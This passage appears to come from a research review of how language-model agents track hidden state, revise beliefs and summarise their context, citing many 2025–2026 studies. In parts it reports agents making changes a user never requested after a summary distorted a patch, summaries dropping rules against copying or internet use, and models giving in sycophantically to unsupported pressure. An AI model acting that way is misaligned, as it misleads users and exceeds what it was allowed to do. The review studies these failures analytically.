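To find out what went wrong after the agent had looked, the researchers varied what it carried forward. In one condition it kept all its glimpses but no notes, and in another it kept its notes but not the earlier glimpses. A third added a map, in which the agent recorded what it had seen at each coordinate. Finally, the researchers pasted the glimpses from the notes condition into their correct places in a single picture and asked the same model to read it. The table gives accuracy on two digits.

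| Model | Whole image | Glimpses | Notes | Notes and map | Notes, then pasted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 22% | 6% | 28% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 13% | 13% | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra reasoning | 79% | 29% | 3% | 5% | 26% |

When the models had to assemble the glimpses themselves, no single format worked best for all of them. The map helped Gemini 3.7 Flash keep its place, cutting the share of moves that returned to an earlier position from 45% to 14%. The pasted picture helped every model. Claude Opus 5 had already seen about 80% of the strokes, and the pasted picture raised its accuracy from 13% to 67% without any new glimpses, so its main difficulty was fitting the pieces together.

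GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem: in the notes condition, it saw parts of both digits in only 38% of runs. When Gemini 3.7 Flash read Sol's pictures instead, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%, because better reasoning or memory could not recover a digit that Sol had not looked at. Gemini was right 87% of the time when both digits were in the picture and never when one was missing.

Agents often stopped exploring earlier when they could watch the picture grow, perhaps because the incomplete picture looked complete enough to answer from. On single digits, GPT-5.6 Terra answered after 7 steps with a growing picture and was right 31% of the time. When it kept notes and saw the picture only at the end, it explored for 24 steps and was right 56% of the time.

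Gemini 3.7 Flash did better when it could run code and decide when to assemble a picture. Without being told to, it wrote programs that stitched its glimpses together. It also looked for longer, and reached 88% on single digits and 63% on pairs. Terra didn't benefit from the same freedom. It worked out a similar method and saved a description for later episodes, but used it in only about 2% of them.

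In InternLM's *RNG-Bench*, a set of partially observed games, most of the remaining errors came from forgetting earlier observations, not from choosing actions badly.

### Exploring rooms

An agent could avoid choosing where to look on a digit, because a digit is small enough to sweep completely. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in three connected rooms with 12 objects and gave them up to 20 steps to learn the layout. They could turn, look, move to an object they could see, and stop when they were ready. They then answered questions about the layout, such as where one object lay relative to another. Some agents saw rendered images, while others received descriptions such as "front-left and near".

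To separate exploring from reasoning, the researchers also gave the models a record of exploration they hadn't done themselves. In the text version, the record came from a simple script that turns around at each location to see every object and needs about nine steps. Both models took more steps than the script when they explored for themselves, but scored lower. GPT-5.2 took 11.4 steps and scored 72.0%, compared with 83.9% from the script's record. Gemini 3 Pro took 13.5 steps and scored 81.5%, compared with 86.7% from the script's record.

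GPT-5.2 tended to go through each new door as soon as it saw one, before finishing the current room, and often stopped with objects still uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro usually scanned a room before leaving it, much like the script. Compared with a more thorough explorer, GPT-5.2 lost 14.5 points by exploring for itself with two rooms and 20.5 with four.

In the image version, both models scored much lower even with a scripted record (57.1% for GPT-5.2 and 60.5% for Gemini 3 Pro), so exploration explains only part of their errors. Three people, each exploring five scenes, averaged 96.4% in under ten steps.

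### Paying for a check

Zhang and colleagues also offered an action that gave the exact coordinates of a visible object. It used 2 points, while an ordinary look used 1, and was meant for resolving doubts. The models chose it so rarely that the researchers left it out of their analysis. It could have helped them, since even in the text version, the maps that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro drew at the end scored only about 75% for the positions of objects.

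*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) presents a grid game in which spending energy to gather information is central. The player sees a 5-by-5 area and has to collect three key fragments, then leave through a door. SCAN widens the view for one step and MEASURE reveals hidden cells nearby, and both use energy. Observations can be wrong. The rules change every 25 steps, the player may be moved elsewhere every 50, and hazards spread.

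Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on the smallest grid, won 50% of its games there and 38% on the largest. GPT-5.2 fell from 48% to 26%. Every model except Qwen3, which hardly ever won, made most of its paid checks in the first few steps and almost none afterward, even though what it had learned could soon be out of date. GPT-5 mini checked the most at the start. Its wins took the fewest steps, but it won less often than the leading models.

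These results don't show how much checking would have been best, because energy is limited and the study compares the models only with each other. In a separate test without the other complications, GPT-5 mini used MEASURE more as the share of hidden cells grew, from never to 2.6 times per game, and won much more often at the highest share. This is encouraging, but each data point comes from only five games.

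The game also shows how a player can leave an assumption untested. Under an undisclosed rule, interacting with certain tiles at high energy produces a key fragment half the time and otherwise leaves an empty cell. A player that gets nothing from the first such tile could conclude that they are all useless and never find out otherwise. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report that some models committed too early to guesses about the hidden rules.

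Unchecked assumptions have the least direct evidence of the faults in this section. An agent could rarely use an action because it is wrongly confident, because it is trying to save points or because it never considers the action, and neither study separates these explanations. The remedy depends on the cause. If an agent has doubts but stops early, a larger budget or a rule based on expected information gain may help. An agent with no doubts has no reason to use a larger budget, so the developer has to make the check compulsory, for example by requiring the agent to re-read a file before overwriting it.

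## Beliefs that ignore evidence and beliefs that drift without it

A compulsory check helps only if the agent updates its beliefs to match what it finds. Suppose a household agent needs a knife. It goes to a countertop and receives a description that includes a knife, but then writes "I still need to find a knife" and searches somewhere else. This failure to revise a belief is called *belief inertia*. In the opposite failure, *belief drift*, an agent knows where the knife is but a few turns later believes it is somewhere else, although it has seen nothing to suggest that the knife moved.

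### A knife in plain view

The knife example comes from *Seeing Isn't Believing*, the study of household agents mentioned earlier. Its agents worked in ALFWorld, a house simulated in text. The researchers collected 100 cases in which a trained agent's reasoning overlooked something it had just observed. For each case they wrote a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and added it to the agent's history. They then compared the model's logits for the two answers, which are the raw scores that determine how likely each next token is:

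v(h, q) = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Here h is the history and q is the question. The second bracket, measured with an empty history, removes any general bias towards "yes" or "no". Reversing the sign of v when the true answer is "no" gives a score that is positive for a correct belief and negative for a wrong one.

Before the agent acted, the score was close to zero, so the agent had no strong belief. After acting but before seeing the result, it held a strong and wrong belief. The observation then raised the score a little but left it negative. In terms of the update formula, the prediction was overconfident and the correction was too weak to undo it.

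The negative score at the end is unsurprising, because the researchers had picked cases in which the agent went on to reason as if it had seen nothing. The measurements also show that the wrong belief was already there before the observation arrived. A crowded context doesn't seem to be the cause, since 95% of the cases still showed the fault when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns.

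Adding a description of the true state to the history made the belief scores positive and clearly raised the success rate. These agents could therefore act correctly once they had the right belief, although a description of the whole state may give an agent more information than the observation did.

Agents also ignore useful information that doesn't contradict any particular belief. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, gpt-oss-120b read about a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs and used it in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models saw a solution file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

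A language model that classified the agents' reasoning found no case where they suspected a trap. In most cases, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, the chance that gpt-oss-120b used a solution it had seen rose from 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents use the environment to fetch information they expect, and rarely to change their plans.

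### A prediction written after the fact

To counter belief inertia, *Seeing Isn't Believing* proposes a routine called Estimate-Verify-Update, or EVU. After each action, the agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with what it observed, and rewrites a short description of the current state. That description replaces most of the history in the next prompt.

The researchers argue that EVU works because the agent commits to a prediction before it sees the result, which makes a mismatch hard to miss. But their formula for the expectation is

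Eₜ ~ π(· | Bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where π is the model, Bₜ₋₁ the previous description, aₜ₋₁ the last action and oₜ the new observation. A real prediction could not depend on oₜ. The ALFWorld prompt has the same problem, since it asks the agent what it expected to see when the result is already available. An agent that has read about the knife can write that it expected one.

The paper's measurements also support this reading. The belief score moved towards the truth as soon as the agent had written its expectation, which would be odd if the expectation only recorded a wrong forecast. EVU may still help by making the agent write about each observation before it acts, but these experiments don't show that predicting first has any value. A proper test would require the agent to write its prediction in the same step as the action.

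The table gives success rates without and with EVU on tasks unlike those used in training. VirtualHome is another simulated household, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before acting | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on example runs | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
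| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The gains are small for the large prompted model, which completed only one more task out of 125 on VirtualHome. Some of the small trained models improved greatly, but much of that may come from replacing the history with a short description. MEM1, which summarises the history without comparing expectations and observations, reached 64.9% on the same ScienceWorld tasks. If its training was otherwise the same, summarising would account for about two thirds of EVU's improvement from 52.8% to 70.8%. EVU also beat a variant in which the agent restated the observation and then described the state, so the comparison step probably contributes something.

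The agent should have changed its belief in all 100 overlooked-observation cases, so they can't show whether EVU also makes agents give up correct beliefs.

### When the right answer is to change nothing

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test for both failures in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, using a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In its rule discovery task, a hidden rule sorts triples of numbers into "yes" and "no", and the model must list every candidate rule that fits all the evidence so far. In circuit diagnosis, the candidates are faults such as a burnt-out resistor, and the evidence is a series of instrument readings. A program computes the exact list of remaining candidates after each turn. This list is a belief state without probabilities, like the set of possible room arrangements in Lee's register.

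In a small example, there are three candidate rules: the numbers ascend, they add up to more than 10, or they lie within 5 of each other.

| Turn | Evidence | Surviving rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4, 9) is "yes" | ascending; sum over 10 |
| 2 | (8, 3, 1) is "no" | ascending |
| 3 | (1, 5, 9) is "yes" | ascending |
| 4 | Correction: (8, 3, 1) is "yes" | sum over 10 |
| 5 | (1, 2, 3) is "no", and the host adds "I am certain the rule is ascending" | sum over 10 |

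At turn 4, the model has to bring back a rule it had crossed out, so it can't work from its last list alone. It has to go back to the evidence. BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure:

- *Failed stay*: new evidence leaves the correct list unchanged, as at turn 3, and the model's list is wrong.
- *Failed update*: a correction changes the correct list, as at turn 4, and the model's list is wrong.
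- *Failed isolation*: the model gives the correct list without an irrelevant remark like the one at turn 5, and a wrong list with it.

Despite their names, the rates measure errors made when a model's belief should stay the same or change, and only some of those errors are drift or inertia. For example, a model that never had the right list counts as failing to stay, and a model that reacts to a correction by crossing out too much counts as failing to update.

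The scoring is also strict, because the model attempts each case three times and fails the case if any attempt fails. In 47% of rule discovery cases, Qwen3.5-9B failed to stay at least once. Its failure rate per attempt could be from 16% to 47%, and would be 19% if all cases were equally hard and the attempts independent.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | With instructions | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
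|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: failed stay | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Rules: failed update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Rules: failed isolation | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuits: failed stay | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Circuits: failed update | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Circuits: failed isolation | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

The instructions were to keep a list of valid evidence, recheck every candidate, restore candidates after corrections and ignore everything else. They made four of the six rates slightly worse. The original model also failed more often when more redundant evidence had accumulated, or when a correction came long after the evidence it replaced.

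In one published transcript, the model dropped a correct belief while reviewing the evidence. It had narrowed the candidates to a single rule, that the middle number is the highest or lowest of the three. It then correctly wrote that (9, −3, −6) breaks this rule and that the host had marked the triple "no". Both facts fit the rule, but the model eliminated it as if they conflicted. It wrote that something must be wrong if no rules were left, but still gave an empty list.

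The isolation rates for this model are based on only 43 test cases per task, so the difference between 83.7% and 81.4% is one case. Some failures would also occur if the remarks had no effect, because the model's answers vary from run to run. With a 19% error rate per attempt, at least one of three pairs would combine a correct answer without the remark and a wrong one with it about 39% of the time. The original model's isolation rates are well above 39%.

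The "noise" consists of hints about the answer, such as praise for a wrong guess or a confident assertion that a wrong answer is correct. Confident assertions did the most damage. The agent is right to ignore these hints because the task is purely logical. In the online shop, however, a colleague's confident remark that the network is down would be evidence, though weaker than a test of the link.

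Larger models make these errors too. In a pilot test on 135 noisy rule-discovery cases, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20% and 47%. All three now have stronger successors.

### Training on the exact belief

Reinforcement learning was far more effective than instructions. The model proposed a list Ŝ, and the program rewarded it according to the overlap with the correct list S*:

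R = |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ ∪ S*|

In the example above, answering "ascending; sum over 10" at turn 4 would earn a reward of ½, because one of the two listed rules is correct. Models trained on rule discovery with this partial credit had an average failure rate of 18.1% across both tasks, compared with 31.1% for those rewarded only for perfect lists.

The test cases used different hidden rules and faults from the training cases, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Training on one task also reduced failures on the other, and scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Isolation failures fell sharply even though training included no irrelevant remarks, plausibly because a model that reliably works out the list from the evidence relies less on hints.

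Xu and colleagues then tried to produce the same improvement by steering. They took cases that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt. Adding a multiple of this difference to the original model's activations cut its three failure rates on rule discovery by 79%, 92% and 49%. However, they had chosen the layer and the multiple on the same examples that they used for scoring. With the same settings, the failure rates on circuit diagnosis fell by 21%, 24% and 13%, which is a better guide to how well the method carries over.

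The training method needs a program that computes the correct belief after every turn. Such a program is possible when the rules or faults come from a closed list, but not for the open-ended problems discussed earlier, where nobody has listed the possible causes.

### Drift as the context grows

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated views before and after they discuss or read something. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to survey questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

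The models' behaviour also changed. In tasks where each choice of tool implied a position, GPT-5's choices switched sides in 40.6% of cases after debate, and Grok 4's in 23.3% after reading. When one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing.

To see what caused the shifts after reading, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, up to 200 per topic. In this smaller test, which covered only 30 combinations of text and topic, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts and between 83% and 90% with the sentences masked. The passages most relevant to a question were evidently not needed to change the answer. The remaining text may still have been relevant, since a book that argues for a political outlook does so throughout.

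Political and moral questions have no agreed answers, so a change of view is not necessarily an error. Zhang and colleagues found drift about plain facts in their room exploration study, in which agents redrew their map of the objects after every step. Although nothing moved during this stage, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often located objects they had already seen, but with less accuracy than one step before. This happened in about a third of checks in the text version and around 40% with images. Any worsening counts, however slight, so part of this may be small variation from redrawing the map.

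The researchers then secretly moved or turned some objects and sent the agents to look again. The agents had earlier changed their beliefs when nothing had happened, but now they often believed an object was still in its old position after seeing it in the new one, particularly in the image version.

Both faults may arise because the model treats its own earlier conclusions, which sit alongside observations in the agent's context, as further evidence. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that, within a conversation, models followed their earlier reasoning about as closely when it was wrong as when it was right. If this explanation is correct, an old conclusion would hold back a needed update, and an error in the latest map or list would carry over into the next one.

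Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used intensive care records to test how an earlier risk estimate affects a new one. They kept a patient's current evidence the same and changed only the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. Some influence could be reasonable, because an earlier estimate may reflect information that is no longer in view. But when including the model's previous judgment changed an estimate, it increased the error more often than it reduced it, and prompting did not fix this.

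### Telling inertia from overreaction

Researchers can look for both faults even when they don't know the correct belief. A Bayesian agent can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident now. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a measure by fitting a line to many updates:

b′ − b = c₀ + c₁b

where b is the earlier belief and b′ the later one. For a well-calibrated Bayesian agent, c₁ is zero. If c₁ is positive, high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which is a sign of entrenchment. If it is negative, beliefs tend to swing back, which is a sign of overreaction to new data.

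*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a similar test and found no entrenchment. The models chose batches of experiments to run, and every model overreacted to the results on every dataset. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices agreed well with their stated beliefs. The negative slope that indicates overreaction can also come from overconfident initial beliefs, which would swing back even if the models weighed the new data correctly. The largest movement came at the first step, which is consistent with this explanation. Either way, belief inertia is not a general property of language models. Llama 3.1 70B's updates in poker, described earlier, were also far too large.

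### Why a cure for stubbornness can cause instability

Raising β, the exponent in the earlier formula for biased updating that sets how strongly an agent reacts to evidence, makes the agent respond more to real evidence but also to remarks it mistakes for evidence. Suppose an agent has even prior odds and β = 0.5. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises its belief to 82%, when the correct figure is 95%. If the agent instead hears a remark that carries no information but mistakes it for evidence with a ratio of 3, its belief rises from 50% to 63%. Increasing β to 1 corrects the response to the observation, but the remark now raises the belief to 75%. Lowering β would weaken the response to both. To improve both responses, the agent has to judge the remark's likelihood ratio better.

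Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a trade-off in four small open models between resisting unsupported objections and accepting evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced how often it gave in by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often it corrected wrong answers when given real evidence by 49 to 54 points. Training it to accept evidence on a set of mathematics problems raised the rate of such corrections by 15 points, but also raised how often it gave in without good reason by 12 points.

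Training on both goals together helped, though no model improved on both in all four datasets. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive the two behaviours, which may be why the behaviours are hard to change separately.

A method can catch more real changes without abandoning more correct beliefs. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) tested a new method on models that track a speaker's emotions as the recording plays. With Qwen2-Audio, the method missed 2.9% of real changes, compared with 17.7% for the best alternative. But it abandoned a correct belief in 53.6% of the steps where nothing had changed, which the steadiest alternative never did. With Qwen2.5-Omni, the same method improved both figures.

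Another approach is to separate evidence from pressure before the model answers. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model first quotes the parts of its prompt that merely push an opinion and the parts that contain relevant information. Software then reduces the model's attention to the opinion-pushing parts and increases its attention to the informative ones. When a user's wrong claim contradicted a supplied passage, Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage 58.2% of the time, up from 44.0%, and the user 5.5% of the time, down from 22.5%. The method depends on picking the right words, since most of the benefit disappeared when the same number of words was chosen at random.

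The benchmark always treats the passage as correct, even though the researchers altered it to contradict a true answer, so a model that keeps the true answer counts as stubborn. The results show that the method makes a model follow supplied information more closely, which is an improvement only when the information is reliable.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight current models in four-turn conversations with various kinds of pressure. With reasoning switched off, all eight almost always held on to well-established facts. On puzzles, they accepted a user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. Hidden state is often more like the puzzles. If a user wrongly insists that the payment database is running, the agent can't check that against anything it learned in training. It may need several logs, or another look at the server, to show that the user is wrong.

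## What the agent carries forward: full history, summaries and explicit beliefs

An agent can go back over several logs only if it still has them. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and long tasks produce more text than fits. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how models also tend to get worse as their context fills, which leads developers to shorten it before it reaches the limit. An agent can carry forward a written summary or an explicit belief with probabilities instead of the whole transcript.

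### One failed call, carried three ways

Suppose the online shop's agent calls an outside service for shipping prices, and the call times out. The service may be overloaded for a few minutes, or its owner may have shut it down for good. Say that the agent gives a shutdown a probability of 20%, and that an overload has a 70% chance of clearing within ten minutes. The agent waits ten minutes and gets another timeout. A shutdown made that certain, while an overload gave it only a 30% chance, so the probability of a shutdown is now

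0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45

A third timeout, ten minutes later, raises the probability to 74%. If the agent had made all three calls within a second, an overload would have had no time to clear, and the probability would have stayed close to 20%.

| What the agent carries | What it has after the third timeout | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | three requests, with their errors and times | nothing, but it has to work out the belief again at every step |
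| Written summary | "The shipping service is down" | the times, and the chance that the fault is temporary |
| Explicit belief | shut down 74%, overloaded 26% | the requests themselves |

A more careful summary would include the times. The explicit belief is enough as long as its list of causes is right. But if the agent later learns that the service hangs on orders of more than 50 items, it would need to know how large its three requests were, and only the transcript contains that.

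### What summaries drop

Most coding agents summarise only when the context is nearly full. The software then prompts the model to summarise its work, discards the rest of the context and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested it on tasks that take hours, such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy the agent can run but not read.

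For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read a million tokens, scores hardly changed whether compaction happened at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. The researchers attribute the mostly mild effect to the agent's progress being in files, which it can read again.

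In the program-rebuilding test, the rules of the task were in the first message, not in any file. They prohibited copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out one of these three rules, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In recorded sessions with real users, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The rebuilding test covered only two programs and used a language model as the judge, so the exact rates are uncertain.

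Saving the full transcript to a file before each compaction left the two larger models' scores on the research papers about the same and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent has no reason to search the file unless it suspects that something is missing, which may be why the file is a poor substitute for having the text in context.

A summary can add incorrect information as well as omit what the agent needs. *Slipstream* (2026) gives a real example of each. A web-browsing agent had three candidate answers, but its summary dropped the correct one, and the agent never recovered it. In the other example, a summary turned a small, targeted patch into an instruction to remove every call to a function, and the agent made changes that the user had not requested.

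### ABBEL: a new summary at every step

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that rewrite their summary at every step. The model runs twice per turn. The first run gets the task instructions, the previous belief, the last action and its result, and writes a new belief. The second run gets only the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action. In a Wordle game where the secret word is GUARD, the belief after the guess STARE lists seven excluded letters and puts A third and R fourth, but doesn't include the guesses themselves. This "belief" is ordinary text and need not contain probabilities.

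The researchers compared models that carried forward a written belief in place of the history with the same models reading the full history. The tasks were Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Twenty Questions, a city-guessing game and simulated customer service. With beliefs, success rates fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By turn 20, these models' beliefs were on average 27%, 21% and 52% as long as the history, respectively. In Twenty Questions, Gemini copied out every answer it had received, so its belief was longer than the history it replaced.

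ABBEL runs the model twice per turn, but this did not always produce more reasoning. In games where R1 did about as well with ABBEL as with the full history, it wrote 24% less reasoning per turn with ABBEL, because with the full history it began each turn by working out again what it knew. Gemini wrote 48% more reasoning with ABBEL than with the full history.

One of R1's Mastermind games shows how a summary can go wrong. The secret code was 4518, and R1 had correctly narrowed it down to 4 and 5 followed by two uncertain digits. It guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were right and in place, and that the fourth was not in the code. Given its earlier belief, that left 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 relied on feedback from a guess it had never made, concluded that the 7 must be correct, and wrote a new belief with only 4527 and 4537, leaving out the correct code. The next turn started from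 that belief, without the real feedback. A further guess could reveal that something was wrong, but R1 could no longer check the feedback to find the mistake.

Training reduced the problem. A reward for winning doesn't tell the model which of its beliefs was at fault, so Lidayan and colleagues also graded the beliefs. For a three-character combination lock, a program worked out which characters were still possible in each position and gave the belief a 1 if it matched exactly and a 0 otherwise. Grading stopped after the first wrong belief, so the model was not penalised for errors it had inherited. For a programming task with a simulated user, where no program could compute the right belief, the grade was

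log π(oₜ | bₜ, aₜ, bₜ₊₁)

This is the log-probability that the model itself assigns to the latest observation oₜ, given the old belief bₜ, the action aₜ and the new belief bₜ₊₁. It rewards a belief for preserving what the agent saw, even if the belief draws the wrong conclusion from it.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after training, with peak token counts in parentheses. For the 16 search questions, the extra training used a penalty on long beliefs instead of a grade.

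| Task | Full history | ABBEL | ABBEL with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: wrong guesses | 9.7 (2,050) | 10.8 (1,050) | 9.0 (800) |
| Programming: tests passed | 51.9% (1,408) | 45.5% (420) | 47.9% (601) |
| 16 search questions: correct answers | 3.63 (9,613) | 3.44 (1,039) | 3.45 (729) |

The saving is largest where observations are long, as in the search task. On that task, ABBEL also got 40% more answers right than MEM1, the summarising method that carries its reasoning forward along with its conclusions. But ABBEL runs the model twice per turn, reading about 1,800 tokens in total, compared with about 1,380 for MEM1. Peak token counts don't show this difference because they measure memory use, not total computation. None of these tasks lasted more than 20 steps.

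### PABU: progress and a few observations

PABU, the method of Jiang and colleagues, carries forward the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions available, the latest observation and a few saved earlier ones. It doesn't use summaries. In a single run, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, updates the stage and picks an action.

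Across eight environments from the AgentGym collection, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, 23.9% better than earlier models that used the full history and learned from the same example runs. It took 9.5 steps on average instead of 13.0. Its prompts are also shorter, so it probably saves proportionally more tokens than steps. Some of the gain may have little to do with memory. Where an example run contained a wasted action, PABU learned to take the next useful action instead, and that alone could shorten its runs.

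After the shipping service timed out, PABU would add the call to its list of actions already tried. That prevents pointless retries if the service has shut down. But it discourages a retry just as much if the service was only overloaded, and the list doesn't record which is more likely.

### Writing down the uncertainty

A written belief can include how sure the agent is. In one design, one model writes short claims about the environment and labels each on a scale from "certain" to "unknown". A second model uses these claims to choose actions and doesn't receive the history. In text-based simulated worlds, training the two together by reinforcement learning improved average results by 14.5 percentage points with Qwen2.5-3B and 5.3 with Qwen3-4B, beating strong agents trained by other reinforcement-learning methods. The context stayed about the same length however long the episode lasted,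 and the labels became better calibrated as evidence came in. Verbal labels suit open-ended tasks because nobody has to list the possible states in advance. But they can't be put into Bayes' rule, so the first model has to estimate how much each observation should change them.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, start from almost the same example as the shipping service. An agent sees repeated timeouts, stores "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. Their system instead stores "permanently failed" and "temporarily limited" as separate conclusions, each with its own number, and returns both whenever the agent looks up the service. When a new observation supports a conclusion, its number p becomes

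p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

where Δ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the new evidence. With Δ = 0.3, a conclusion at 0.40 rises to 0.58 after one supporting observation and 0.71 after two. If an observation supports a rival conclusion instead, the number drops to 0.25.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers aren't a posterior, and the numbers for rival conclusions needn't add up to 1. The formula also doesn't account for how likely the observation would be if the conclusion were false. Three timeouts within a second are almost as likely in an overload as in a shutdown, so Bayes' rule would leave the odds almost unchanged. But the formula raises the number for "permanently failed" each time the system counts a timeout as support for it.

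Keeping the alternative in the agent's memory may matter more than the exact number, because it gives the agent a reason to try again. The system had the best average results among the memory methods compared on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and on ALFWorld's household tasks. Neither benchmark mainly tests unreliable tools, so these results are limited evidence of how well the method would handle the timeouts that motivated it. LoCoMo's conversations also average only about 9,000 tokens, which current models can read in full.

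### The Belief-State Engine: probabilities from outside the model

The Belief-State Engine of Chattopadhayay and Halder moves the probability calculation out of the model, as the register did for room swaps. Ordinary software starts from a prior, applies the prediction and correction steps after every action, and shows the model a list of states with their probabilities. The model never sees the history, so two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt.

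This software raised GPT-4o's average score from −12.00 to 3.06 in the tiger problem described at the start. It also raised token use to 1,270 per episode, compared with 459 for the agent that saw only the latest sound and 249 for the one that kept a belief in words. Most of the increase came from running the model more often, because it now listened before opening a door.

A second run with the same settings makes the improvement less certain. It succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes, compared with 38 of 40 in the first run, and its average score was −9.23.

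The other test was a simulated computer network with six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 possible states. The agent could scan a machine, with some risk of a wrong result, or attack it.

| Network task, 40 episodes each | Average score | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | −5.40 | 16,680 |
| Belief in words | 7.87 | 17,443 |
| Belief-State Engine | −2.80 | 23,010 |

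The scores varied so much that these differences could be due to chance, so the abstract's claim that the engine improved results in both tasks is too strong. The engine's agent did show some sign of behaving more consistently. When two histories implied the same belief, its choices after each were more similar than those of the agent with a belief in words, but this comparison used 24 pairs of histories.

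All this requires someone to supply a correct model of the world, meaning T and O from the first section. For the shipping service, the developer would have to know how often such services shut down and how quickly overloads clear. Chattopadhayay and Halder state that their guarantees fail if the model is wrong. Even with a correct model, they guarantee only that the agent acts on the right belief, not that it acts well. The machines in the network task also never changed state, which made the task easier than a real network in that respect and meant it did not test the prediction step.

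### How a false entry becomes evidence

The agent in the earlier example has a 20% belief that the shipping service has shut down, and its summary contains the sentence "The shipping service appears to be down." At the next compaction, the model has this sentence but not the timeouts behind it. If it treats the sentence as a separate report that is three times as likely if the service has shut down as if it hasn't, the belief rises from 20% to 43%. Repeating this mistake at the next two compactions raises it to 69% and then 87%, because the agent has counted the same timeouts four times without calling the service again.

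The note also affects what the agent observes next. An agent that believes the service is gone stops calling it, so it never gets the successful reply that would prove the note wrong. Liao and colleagues call this *self-reinforcing error*. Similarly, Slipstream points out that the agent's later behaviour can't serve as an independent check on the summary, because every later step starts from it.

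Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this kind of error in an agent that played Pokémon Blue. The software around the model, built by independent developer Joel Zhang, summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. The agent also kept a list of goals. In what the report calls "context poisoning", false statements about the state of the game got into both the goals and the summaries, and they often took a very long time to undo. Meanwhile the agent pursued impossible goals. For example, it tried to make a guard move by walking into a house and out again.

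Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's play and looked for hallucinations. It read the same context, including the same false notes, and the report lists its guidance among the causes of the agent's fixations. The map was more accurate because the software filled it in from the game's memory as the agent explored.

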